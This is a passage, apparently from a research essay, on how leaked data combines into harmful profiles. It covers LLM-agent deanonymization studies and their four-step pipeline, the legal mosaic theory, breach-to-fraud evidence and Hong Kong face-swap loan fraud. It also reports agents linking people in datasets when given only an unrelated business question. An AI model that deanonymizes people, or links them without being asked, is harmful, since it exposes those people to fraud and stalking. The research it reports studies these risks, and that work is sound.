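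The attack worked because both sources recorded a film, a rating and a date in the same form. The researchers also tuned the scoring settings by hand, and a different kind of data would have needed a new design. A forum comment about a film has no separate field for the rating or the date. To link such text to a person, somebody had to read it, guess what it revealed about the writer and search for candidates. That took hours of skilled work, so it was mostly worth doing for valuable targets.

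### Language models and ordinary text

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this work. Its best-known figures come from two different kinds of experiment, both of which measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of all targets that the attacker identifies correctly. An attacker who guesses only when very sure has high precision and low recall.

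In one experiment, an agent (a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds) tried to name the people behind accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn page, so they could check the agent's answers. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent the result. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right, and it made no guess for nearly all the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On Reddit, which covers a much broader range of topics, the agent named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. The researchers thought this was because many of the career posts never mentioned an employer or a project.

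The other experiment worked in the opposite direction, from a known person to an anonymous account. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They divided the work into four steps:

- Extract: a language model reads everything a user has posted and summarises it as a short biography.
- Search: another model turns each biography into an embedding of its meaning, and the program finds the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile.
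- Reason: a cheap model picks the most likely account from the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
- Calibrate: the program keeps only the matches whose confidence score exceeds a threshold, which the attacker can raise to make fewer mistakes.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix Prize attack to 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

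| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix Prize attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All four steps, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method found the accounts of about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes, while the older method found one person's account. The older method was built for film ratings, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The row for Extract and Search alone is more informative. It shows that finding similar biographies is not enough to be sure of a match, and that most of the gain at high precision came from having a model examine the shortlist.

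Two further tests on Reddit users are relevant to old leaks. In one, the researchers split each person's comments into two periods at least a year apart and tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users at 99% precision, so what people write about themselves can still identify them a year later. The other test used only comments about films. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Each extra leak of someone's writing may therefore make them easier to match.

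Lermen and colleagues caution that their test profiles were easier than most. People who link their account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and probably reveal more in their posts than someone who is. The researchers expect recall to be lower for other people but see no reason for the rate of wrong guesses to rise. Even if they are right, precision would fall for another reason. In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account to find, whereas many people in one leak will be missing from another. If π is the share of people who do have a true match, then

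precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

where *T* is the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, *M* is the share it matches to the wrong record, and *F* is the share of people without a true match to whom it assigns one anyway. In an invented example, *T* is 45%, *M* is 0.5% and *F* is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If one person in 100 has a match, it is 31%, so most of the joined profiles would mix up two people.

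An attacker can compensate by raising the confidence threshold, but will then find fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their method would still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. By the formula, that would require no more than about one false match per million people without a true match. The test included only 5,000 such people, too few to support the estimate.

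### Agents and weak clues

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix Prize attack with agents that received only general instructions. Each agent had to find the right record among 1,000. With eight known ratings, both the agents and the original method succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two ratings, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method, or 60.2% with a looser date setting. An agent based on Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, but its results varied widely between runs. For tidy tables with plenty of overlap, agents therefore add little accuracy, but they remove the need for a specialist to design the attack.

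The same researchers also studied search histories that AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. From about 1.6 million histories, they picked 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which people had searched for their own names. A web-searching agent proposed identities, and the researchers could confirm 10 of them from public evidence. This result doesn't show how often the agent would identify ordinary users, because the researchers chose histories that were rich in clues.

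Agents also made links that nobody had asked for. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, with exactly one person in common. They asked the agents an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. When asked to find the overlap, both models did so at least 80% of the time. An instruction to protect privacy reduced linking almost to zero, but a thief has no reason to give that instruction.

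Anonymous texts are a harder test when their writers haven't publicly revealed who they are. Anthropic, an AI company, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing direct identifiers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it had correctly identified 9 of them. Ko and colleagues confirmed the identities of 6 scientists. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who weren't scientists, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against the real names, and some correct matches may have been impossible to confirm. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than the 67% from Hacker News to how often an ordinary person's anonymous text can be traced to them.

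Because there were no confirmed identities for the real interviews, Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial ones with a language model. They based each on web pages about a real person who had done a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. The best agents named 47% to 48% of these people. This method favours the attacker, since every interview contains facts that are already on the web. It is mainly useful for testing defences. On a sample of 143 interviews, standard software for masking names and places only reduced the agents' average success from 75% to 62%, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a length of time. Replacing personal details with false ones reduced it to 34%. Some agents noticed the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

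### From public profiles to stolen files

These researchers worked with public posts, published datasets, artificial records and a few chat logs from their own group, not stolen files. Applying their findings to breaches is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some kinds of leak than for others.

Many leaked files, apparently including some of Mercor's, are unstructured: emails, PDF letters, support tickets and chats. Software could already search such files for anything with a fixed format, such as a card number, but it couldn't reliably tell that "my daughter" in an email was the patient named in an attached letter. A language model can read both and list the people, dates and relationships they mention, producing something close to a table. The Extract step did this with forum posts, and there is no obvious reason it would fail on emails.

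Stolen files are easier to link than the test material because they contain names. The researchers had to remove names to make their tests difficult, while a leaked mailbox is full of names, signatures and telephone numbers. A thief often needs only to decide whether two records with similar names belong to the same person. But stolen files are harder in other ways. Each Hacker News biography came from one author's posts, while an email thread mixes several writers who discuss other people, and a model may attach a fact to the wrong person. Leaked collections such as the one Pollock examined also contain old and invented records.

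Language models may also be able to identify who wrote the unsigned or anonymous documents in a leak. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Because the reviews had never been public, this test is the closest of these to a leak of confidential documents. Success depended on how much of the author's other writing the model had seen in training, and academic reviewers publish far more under their own names than most people in a customer database do.

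Cost also limits how thieves would use agents. At $1 to $4 per profile, using agents to profile all 40,000 people in one plaintiff's estimate of the Mercor breach would cost $40,000 to $160,000, and profiling the 13 million in IDScan.net's lower estimate would cost at least $13 million. Matching records on a shared email address or Social Security number costs almost nothing per person, so bulk fraud will probably continue to rely on it. Unless prices fall a long way, thieves are more likely to use agents on selected people, such as company executives, the wealthy or a former partner.

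Companies that provide language models can refuse requests to identify people, but this offers limited protection. Lermen and colleagues point out that the four steps of their method look like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. Two of the five best-performing agents in Wen and Li's test used freely downloadable models, which no provider can monitor.

Wrong matches can also cause harm. In Wen and Li's tests, an agent sometimes had the right name in its search results but did not choose it. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages can tolerate many such errors because they lose little by messaging the wrong person. Someone searching for a person in hiding needs only one correct match and can check each candidate by hand, but a stranger with a similar history may receive an unwanted visit.

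## Why can joined leaks do more harm than each leak alone?

A joined profile tells a thief more than its parts did, but only sometimes does it cause more harm than the same leaks would have caused separately. Write harm(A) for the loss a person can expect if leak A gets out alone, harm(B) for the loss from leak B alone, and harm(A and B) for the loss if both get out. The two leaks are complements if

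harm(A and B) > harm(A) + harm(B)

and substitutes if the left side is smaller than the right.

A photograph of someone's face and their driving licence number are usually complements, because a thief needs both to forge a licence that shows the person's face beside their genuine number. Two leaks of the same home address are substitutes, because a thief who already has the address learns almost nothing from another copy. The extra copy may still do a little harm by giving more people the address and by helping to confirm an old record in collections as unreliable as the one Pollock examined.

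### The check decides whether leaks are complements

The same pair of leaks can be complements at one organisation and substitutes at another. Take the earlier invented example of an identity check, now with two independent parts instead of three. Leaked material for one part raises a thief's chance of passing that part from *q* = 5% to *p* = 90%, and the thief's chance of getting through is:

| What the thief has | Thief must pass both parts | Passing either part is enough |
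|---|---|---|
| No leaked material | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Leak A or leak B alone | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| Both leaks | 81% | 99% |
| Sum of the increases from each leak alone | 8.5 points | 161.5 points |
| Increase from both leaks together | 80.75 points | 89.25 points |

At the strict organisation, the two leaks together add 72.25 points more than the sum of their separate effects. At the lax one, they add 72.25 points less. The size of the gap is the same in both cases:

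(*p*² − *q*²) − 2*q*(*p* − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)²

For the lax check, where passing either part is enough, the calculation gives the same square with a minus sign. One leak already causes most of the harm, so the other adds little.

Generative models raise *p* by making leaked photographs and recordings more useful, which widens the gap and makes the leaks stronger complements. They may also raise *q*, the chance of passing without any leaked material, for instance when a forger invents a document from scratch. Leaks then matter less, because the thief could have managed without them.

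### From state secrets to a tracked car

American courts accepted that harmless facts can become harmful when combined long before anyone applied the idea to data breaches. They call this the mosaic theory, and they first used it to help the government keep secrets. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court ruled that a former CIA officer could not publish classified material without the agency's approval, reasoning that a fact that looks trivial to a judge may matter a great deal to someone who knows the background. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the alleged interception of their messages, and another appeals court let the government refuse to confirm or deny it. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to let the agency withhold the names of universities where its researchers had worked, since an informed observer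 might use them to work out who the researchers were.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court used the same idea to protect a private individual. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record, most of which was already public in various courthouses and police stations. The Court ruled against them, seeing a large difference between papers scattered across the country and a summary in "a single clearinghouse of information" (quoted in Kerr, 2012, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*).

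Police surveillance brought the theory into constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for anything courts count as a search. Watching a car on a public road does not count. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and the appeals court in Washington ruled that this was a search, even though tracking a single trip would not have been. Judge Ginsburg's opinion explained that one trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but the same trip followed some weeks later by a visit to a baby shop reveals much more. The places a person never visits can also be informative.

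When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority avoided the question by ruling that attaching the device to the car was itself a search. But five justices suggested in separate opinions that long-term tracking is a search even without a physical intrusion. Justice Alito asked whether the police had gone beyond what society expects of an investigation into that kind of crime. Justice Sotomayor asked whether the government could discover people's beliefs and habits "more or less at will". In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements.

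### The argument and Kerr's objections

Put step by step, the argument for the mosaic theory is:

1. A single observation of someone in public reveals little, and nobody can reasonably object to it.
2. Many observations together can reveal things that none of them reveals alone, such as an illness or an affair.
3. People do not expect one observer to have all these observations, because gathering them used to cost too much.
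4. Privacy depends on what the observer ends up knowing, whatever steps led there.

It follows that a series of acceptable steps can invade someone's privacy. The second premise is the best supported, with further evidence from the linkage research on films, postcodes and forum posts. The third was plainly true when tracking a car for a month took teams of officers. It gets weaker as people get used to being tracked, unless "expect" means what they are entitled to expect.

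Kerr, the law professor who named the Fourth Amendment version, doesn't dispute that combined facts can be intimate. He rejects the fourth premise as a basis for legal rules because courts have always judged an investigation one step at a time. If an officer in a flat moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court asks separately whether each act is a search. Police have long built cases from many small steps that needed no warrant, and courts have regarded this as good police work.

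His main objection is that nobody can determine where the mosaic begins. If 28 days of tracking is too much, is 14, or 3.6? If a device switches on for only one hour a day over 28 days, a court would have to decide whether that counts as four weeks of tracking or 28 hours. Courts would also have to decide whether to add GPS data to camera footage, whether to combine two officers' work on separate cases, and when old surveillance stops counting.

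Kerr also asks who has to combine the data. The police might collect a lot of it and never combine it, or combine it in a database that nobody analyses. A private company might gather the records and the police only study them. That case is hard because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it. Kerr expects that judges would need years to settle such questions, and that the technology would have changed by then. He prefers a rule that always treats certain steps as searches.

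The lower courts partly bore him out. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, reports that some accepted the theory after 2018 and others rejected it. A Cato Institute commentary on *Maynard* acknowledged that Kerr's objections were forceful but argued that the law would still need to move towards the mosaic view, because technology was making it easy to gather and combine information that had once been too costly to assemble. It compared this shift to the twentieth century's move away from judging searches by property rights alone.

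That reply is persuasive on the need for some change, but it doesn't settle when a police officer needs a warrant, and the officer needs a yes or no before acting. Kerr's objection has less force against a claim about harm, because an estimate of loss can rise gradually and nobody needs to find the exact leak at which a profile becomes a mosaic.

### What the Supreme Court did in *Chatrie*

The question arose again in *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The data on Chatrie covered only two hours. The government argued that data from so short a period reveals little,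 so police need no warrant to obtain it.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three and held that obtaining the data was a search. It noted that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. More fundamentally, it refused to make protection depend on how much data the police collect. Its objections to a time limit resemble Kerr's. In a footnote, the majority asked where such a limit would fall: "In two hours, or six hours, or one day, or six days?" It also asked whether the clock would restart if an officer requested the morning's data and then the afternoon's.

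Law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory, since a court that protects two hours of data has little need to add up longer periods. That seems right for phone location, but it is less clear for surveillance in which a single observation remains lawful. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), Tokson contrasts an officer photographing a house from the pavement, which is plainly allowed, with a hidden camera filming the same house for months, which perhaps should not be. He calls the idea of never considering duration "misguided".

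Aggregation still mattered to the Court's reasoning. The majority thought two hours was enough partly because the police could choose any two hours from a database that recorded each phone's position about every two minutes. It worried more about how much data Google held than about how much the police took. Justice Alito, dissenting, replied that bank records can be just as revealing and still need no warrant. He added that a single company now often runs phone plans, payments and shopping sites, and has reasons to combine its customers' data across them. If such a company is breached, the thief gets a profile that is already assembled.

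### Bee stings, composition effects and network harms

Privacy scholars have described similar problems outside criminal law. Solove, an American law professor, compares many privacy harms to bee stings, because one may do little damage while thousands can kill. He also uses the film *Office Space*, in which three friends take a fraction of a cent from every transaction in their employer's account. Only the stings illustrate complements, because enough of them together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, while the stolen fractions simply add up.

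In Solove's clearest example of complements, a website improperly collects some data about a visitor, and nothing happens. Ten years later, someone combines it with another dataset, and the visitor is refused a loan or barred from flying. Anyone measuring the harm on the day of collection would have found almost none, even though the later harm depended on that data. Solove also stresses how much harm varies between people. Disclosing a home address matters little for most people but can put the life of someone in hiding at risk.

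*Data Protection's Composition Problem* (Fluitt, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses "composition effects" to mean the cumulative results of using data about the same people several times. It describes a "tyranny of small decisions", in which steps that each seem minor together lead society to disaster. This places the problem with the organisations releasing data rather than with the thief. Even if each organisation judges its own release carefully and correctly, the combined effect may be unacceptable, because nobody is responsible for judging it.

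*Network Harms* (Wang, 2024) quotes that passage and applies the idea to data brokers, companies that collect and sell data about people who are not their customers. A buyer can purchase files from several brokers, undo any anonymisation by comparing them, and combine the results. Wang calls the resulting injuries network harms and concludes that the harm from one broker's sales depends partly on what other brokers sell. Brokers have little reason to prevent this, because they can sell the same file repeatedly and keep the revenue while the people in the file bear the consequences. Wang wants courts to take this into account when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sues a broker for unfair practices.

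Wang gives the example that millions of people may share a birthday, but far fewer also have a dog, a red car and two children. About 930,000 of 340 million Americans share any given birthday, ignoring the year. If we assume, for illustration, that 40% have a dog, 8% drive a red car and 15% have exactly two children, and that these facts are independent, about 4,500 people fit all four. A ZIP code alone would leave about 10,000 candidates. Combined with the other four facts, it cuts the expected number of other people who fit to roughly one-seventh. A leak containing only the four facts or only the ZIP code is therefore a poor guide to who someone is, but the two together usually identify one person.

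Wang's statement that data becomes "exponentially more powerful" as it accumulates has a limit. Once the data fits only one person, another fact can reveal something new about them but can't identify them any further.

### Why nobody can add up the privacy loss from leaks

For one kind of data release, mathematicians can calculate a limit on the total loss. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, is a standard for publishing statistics with carefully chosen random noise. Nissim is also a co-author of the 2019 article on composition. A release meets the standard at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible results,

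Pr[result from *D* is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[result from *D*′ is in *S*]

With a small ε, the published result would have been almost as likely if any given person had been left out, so it reveals little about whether that person was included. If an organisation makes two releases with independent noise, the probabilities multiply, and so do the limits:

*e*^ε₁ × *e*^ε₂ = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The ε values of separate releases add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total of at most 1. Together they can multiply an observer's odds that someone is in the data by at most *e*, about 2.7. An observer who started with a 1% estimate could reach at most 2.7% after seeing all ten, whatever other information they had. An organisation can set a limit on the total ε in advance and stop publishing when it is reached.

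A stolen file contains none of the noise that differential privacy adds. If it lists a person's name beside their Social Security number, that result would normally have had zero probability without their record, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality. There are then no finite ε values to add up when the next file leaks. In practice, the harm is still limited by how much a thief can get out of one victim. That limit depends on the victim's savings, relationships and circumstances and on the checks that organisations use, so nobody can calculate it from a list of what has leaked.

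### From one collector to many careless holders

The constitutional version of the mosaic theory fits breaches badly. In *Maynard* and *Carpenter*, one known party, the state, gathered the pieces for a purpose, and a court could forbid it to do so without a warrant. With breaches, a car rental firm's supplier and a recruitment company each accidentally lose a piece, and a stranger may or may not join the pieces. The Fourth Amendment restricts none of these parties. Breach victims can already show that something wrong has happened, because a breach is unauthorised access. They need the theory to show how large the harm is.

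The older secrecy cases are a closer match. In those cases, the government held a harmless-looking fact and could not know which other facts a foreign intelligence service already had. Similarly, a company holding licence scans cannot know what other data thieves have. But if any fact might be the missing piece, the argument justifies withholding everything, and a judge who cannot see the other facts has to take the government's word for it. A breach victim's claim is just as untestable if it says only that the leak could someday complete a profile. A better claim would identify the other leaked data, explain which check the combination defeats, and give some reason to think that a thief could get both.

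That last condition is the breach version of Kerr's question about who puts the pieces together. Two leaks that different thieves hold, and never share, do roughly the sum of their separate harms. If *a* is the chance that one thief obtains both and realises that they concern the same person, and *L* is the loss when a thief gets through the strict check, the extra harm from the combination is about

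*a* × (*p* − *q*)² × *L*

The legal cases are little help in estimating *a*, because they concern collections that a single holder had already assembled. But the repackaged AT&T file shows that people do join leaks, and the open databases that UpGuard and SOCRadar found were probably assembled the same way. So *a* is above zero for widely traded files. It is probably still small for two obscure files, although language models should raise it by matching messy records cheaply. For a driving licence scan, *a* is 1 because the pieces leak together.

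Data brokers are more like breached companies than the police are, since there are many brokers and the buyer joins their data. Still, a broker chooses to sell and can refuse a buyer, while a breached company has no say in who steals its data or what other companies have lost. But a company can check what has already leaked before it decides what to collect. A business that started storing voice recordings in 2026 could easily have found out that most Americans' Social Security numbers were already for sale.

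The harm a leak adds depends on which leaks came before it, which makes it harder to divide the blame between breached organisations. In the invented example with the strict check, leak A adds 4.25 percentage points to the thief's chance if it comes first, but 76.5 points, or 18 times as much, if leak B is already out. The claim that new leaks hardly matter because everything has already leaked is true of another copy of the same Social Security number, but not of the first leak of a person's face or voice. Earlier breaches make that leak worse, because the thief may already have everything else the check requires.

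## What evidence links leaked data to later fraud?

For almost twenty years, researchers have studied whether data breaches increase identity theft, meaning the use of someone's personal data without permission to spend from their existing accounts or open new ones in their name. The evidence for the separate claim that criminals have fed leaked faces, voices or documents into generative models consists of a few police cases and some FBI complaint figures.

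### Counting breaches and comparing places

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, looked for identity theft resulting from the 24 largest breaches that the news media reported between January 2000 and June 2005. GAO's *Personal Information* (2007) described the evidence of such theft as limited and its full extent as unknown. Three of the breaches had led to fraud on existing accounts and one to fraudulent new accounts, according to InformationWeek's *Link Between Data Breaches And ID Theft Unclear, GAO Reports*. The trade news site insideARM reported that GAO found no evidence of identity theft in 18 others, which leaves two in neither group.

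Four in 24 is a minimum, because it counts only fraud that had been detected and linked to the breach by the time of the review. It leaves out any stolen data that thieves first used after 2007. The government also had no comprehensive data on breaches, so the GAO relied on press coverage and three private organisations.

Later researchers compared numbers of breaches and identity thefts instead of following single breaches. In *More Than a Suspect*, Bisogni and Asghari (2020) collected American incidents from 2005 to 2017 and found that state size explained the correlation between the two. Large states have more organisations to breach and more residents to defraud, so both totals rise even if neither affects the other. State totals could still miss a real effect, because a breached company's customers may live anywhere in the country.

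Mezzetti, Muthukuda and Yuan (2024), in *Crime in the Digital Age*, used smaller areas and a stronger design. They compared the change in identity theft in areas where a local organisation was hacked between 2015 and 2018 with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effects of national trends and lasting differences between areas, including size. A local hack led to 0.792 to 1.044 more identity thefts per 10,000 people in the following year, a rise of 42% to 77%.

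The percentages are high because the starting rate is tiny, at no more than about 2.5 thefts per 10,000 people. A national survey found more than 23 million victims in 2018, or roughly 700 per 10,000, so Mezzetti and colleagues must have counted only a small part of all identity theft, perhaps the cases that victims reported to an authority. News of a local hack could lead more people to check their accounts and report old fraud, which would raise the count without any extra theft. Their method also can't detect the effect of a breach at a national company, since that reaches every area at once and looks like a national trend. Even so, theirs is the best evidence here that ordinary breaches, not only famous ones, lead to some fraud.

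### What a national survey shows about very large breaches

The most detailed estimates for national breaches come from *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026). The paper combines the 2008, 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021 waves of the Identity Theft Supplement, a set of questions that the US government adds to its national crime survey. Together, these waves include more than 41,000 victims aged 16 or over. The estimated totals for the whole population are 11.7 million victims in 2008, 25.6 million in 2016 and 23.9 million in 2021.

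The researchers took their breach data from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and added reports from health authorities and two states. They defined a mega-breach as one that exposed at least 10 million records, and counted mega-breaches within three months of each other as one event, which left 19 events. For each event, they compared the number of victims per month in the six months before with the number in a six-month window afterwards. Because victims need time to notice a theft, they repeated the comparison with the later window starting zero to eight months after the breach.

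The rise was statistically significant when the window began one or two months after the breach, but not when it began three or more months after. The significant increases were between 175,000 and 190,000 extra victims a month, nearly a tenth of the roughly two million a month that the recent surveys imply. As a placebo test, the researchers ran the same comparison on months without a mega-breach and found no significant rise at any delay.

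The placebo result matters because identity theft was growing for much of the period, so almost any month might have had more victims after it than before. The finding is still fragile. The researchers tried nine delays, and the two that passed share five of their six months, so they amount to little more than one result. The survey also ran in only six of the fourteen years, and the monthly series fills the gaps by interpolation. Publicity could also explain the result, because people who hear about a huge breach may check their accounts and discover older fraud.

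To put a price on a breach, Alkarmi and colleagues first estimated what a theft costs the average victim. They added the money the victim never got back, legal fees, the value of the time spent sorting out the problem, and medical costs from distress. In 2021 dollars this came to $1,110 in 2008, $853 in 2014, $244 in 2018 and $296 in 2021. The lower bound for a breach is then

cost = extra victims per month × 6 months × cost per victim

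The upper bound tries to capture the thefts that come later. It treats leaked records as a pool that loses 20% of its usefulness every month, and estimates how many identity thefts the country had in each month for every 100,000 records in the pool. For a breach of *B* records, the projected number of victims is

victims = Σ *B* × 0.8^*m* × *C*ₘ / 100,000

where *m* is the number of months since the breach, counted from the second month to December 2021, and *C*ₘ is the number of victims per 100,000 pooled records in that month. Multiplying each month's victims by the cost per victim at the time gives the total cost.

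| | Heartland (January 2009) | Target (December 2013) | Equifax (September 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of company | Card payment processor | Retailer | Credit reference agency |
| Records exposed | 130 million | 40 million | 147 million |
| Extra victims, lower bound | 534,000 | 358,000 | 1.08 million |
| Cost, lower bound | $593 million | $306 million | $264 million |
| Projected victims, upper bound | 171.8 million | 5.49 million | 6.95 million |
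| Cost, upper bound | $179.1 billion | $4.06 billion | $1.72 billion |
| Settlement | $107 million | $18.5 million | Up to $700 million |

The upper bound for Heartland is impossible. It projects more victims than there were records, and the cost it projects is nearly 14 times what the same researchers estimate for all identity theft in the country in 2008. The error arises because the method divides all identity theft by the leaks on record, which assumes that every theft began with one of them. When few leaks were on record, each appeared to cause an enormous amount of crime. The projections for Target and Equifax have the same flaw to a lesser degree.

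The lower bounds are more believable, but Heartland's is doubtful too. That breach fell between the 2008 and 2012 surveys, so at least part of the rise after it probably comes from interpolating the months between them. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax theft, and spies have little reason to take out loans in strangers' names. If they kept the data to themselves, publicity or coincidence explains the million extra victims better than the breach does.

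### Do further leaks add less?

The most serious objection to the idea that leaks compound is saturation, the claim that once most people's data has leaked, each further leak adds little harm. If new leaks mainly completed profiles begun by older ones, the number of victims per leaked record should have risen as leaks accumulated.

Alkarmi and colleagues found, by contrast, that the number of victims per leaked record fell over time. Their fitted curve gives about 54,000 victims a month for every 100,000 pooled records at the time of the Heartland breach, 5,100 at the time of Target and 1,600 at the time of Equifax. The text of their paper gives different rates (75,205, 7,841 and 1,001), but their projected victim totals match the curve. They suggest that the rate fell partly because fraud detection improved and partly because, by 2017, a new leak mostly exposed people whose data had already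 leaked.

A second model estimates how many different people the leaks reached:

1 − μₜ = (1 − μₜ₋₁) × exp(−1.4 *r*ₜ / (*N*ₜ × *Y*))

Here μₜ is the share of the population already exposed by period *t*, *r*ₜ is the number of records leaked in that period, *N*ₜ is the population aged 16 and over, and *Y* is the number of separate accounts or identities per person that could be exposed. The factor 1.4 allows for unreported leaks and for several records about one person. If 100 million records leak every year in a population of 260 million and *Y* is 1, the leaks expose 108 million new people in the first year, 63 million in the second, 37 million in the third and 22 million in the fourth. When the researchers counted newly exposed people instead of records, the ratio of victims to exposures no longer fell and stayed around one to one.

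The formula has saturation built into it, so a good fit shows only that the data are compatible with saturation. Better record-keeping could produce the same fall in victims per record. The researchers describe the early breach data as sparse, and if the list of breaches becomes more complete each year, the number of victims per listed record can fall even when the risk from each record hasn't changed.

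The lower bounds rest on 0.4 extra victims for every 100 leaked records at Heartland, 0.9 at Target and 0.7 at Equifax, which shows no saturation. Equifax has the lowest cost of the three only because the average theft cost the victim much less by then. Alkarmi and colleagues attribute much of that change to chip cards. From October 2015, American card networks made the shop or the card issuer pay for counterfeit card fraud, depending on which had not adopted chips, and losses from copied cards fell sharply. Thieves moved to online purchases, which banks refund more readily. The survey was also redesigned in 2016, with a 41% larger sample, which may account for some of the drop in the average victim's loss.

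The strongest evidence for saturation does not depend on a model. The number of victims more than doubled between 2008 and 2016, then stayed near 24 million while leaked records continued to multiply. The cause may have been repeated data, better bank checks or a limit on how many frauds criminals can carry out, but extra leaks did not bring a proportional increase in victims. This plateau counts against the claim that leaks always compound.

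The plateau is much weaker evidence about faces and voices. The last survey wave was in 2021, before voice clones and live face swaps became cheap, and the leaked records were mostly text. The researchers gave all records the same weight and assumed that each loses a fifth of its value every month, which leaves 7% after a year. That may suit a card number, but it is implausible for a date of birth. They say the choice of rate is not critical because the fitted curve compensates for it. That may be true for the total number of victims, but the rate still determines how soon after a breach the harm occurs, and a rate of 20% puts almost all of it in the first year. The short-term test also misses delayed harm, because it counts a theft that happens years after a breach as part of the baseline for measuring the effect of the next breach.

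Their cost estimates also leave out losses that fall on someone other than the victim, and these grew enormously during the pandemic. Fraudsters used other people's identities to claim American unemployment benefits, and ProPublica (2022) reported estimates of the benefit systems' losses ranging from about $90 billion to $250 billion or more. By comparison, Alkarmi and colleagues put the cost of all identity theft to its victims in 2021 at $7.1 billion. Nobody has traced the benefit fraud to particular breaches, and some of it may not have involved stolen identities. But much of the data must have leaked years before, and it became valuable when governments began paying large sums to applicants after weak checks. Data that seemed saturated in 2018 could still do a lot of harm once a new use for it appeared.

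### Altered identity cards in Hong Kong

The clearest documented frauds that combine other people's documents with generative tools come from Hong Kong, where banks let customers open accounts online by uploading an identity card and a selfie. In the city's first such case, in 2023, police arrested six people over eight stolen identity cards. Lenders required a live selfie as well as a scan of the card, so the group used AI-generated images to mimic the cardholders, according to the South China Morning Post.

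Reports differ on what the group obtained. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports 54 bank accounts and up to 90 loan applications, four of which succeeded and brought in HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). Biometric Update's *Deepfake image scams rise; experts say better detection needed for darker skin* reports at least 20 applications and one approved loan of HK$70,000. Both could be right if the group used face swaps in only some of its applications.

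In another case, police arrested eight people who had allegedly applied for bank accounts 44 times, using at least 21 identity cards that their owners had reported lost. Thirty of the applications succeeded. Police said the group had first tried blending a member's face with the cardholder's so the portrait would resemble both. According to the AI Incident Database, only half of the successful applications used a blended face. For the rest, the group put a member's own photograph on the card, which doesn't require generative AI.

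The bank's software compared the selfie with the card, and the two matched because the fraudster had supplied both. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that Hong Kong's banks had no official record of residents' faces to compare them with. A blended portrait would help a fraudster more if the check also used a genuine photograph of the cardholder.

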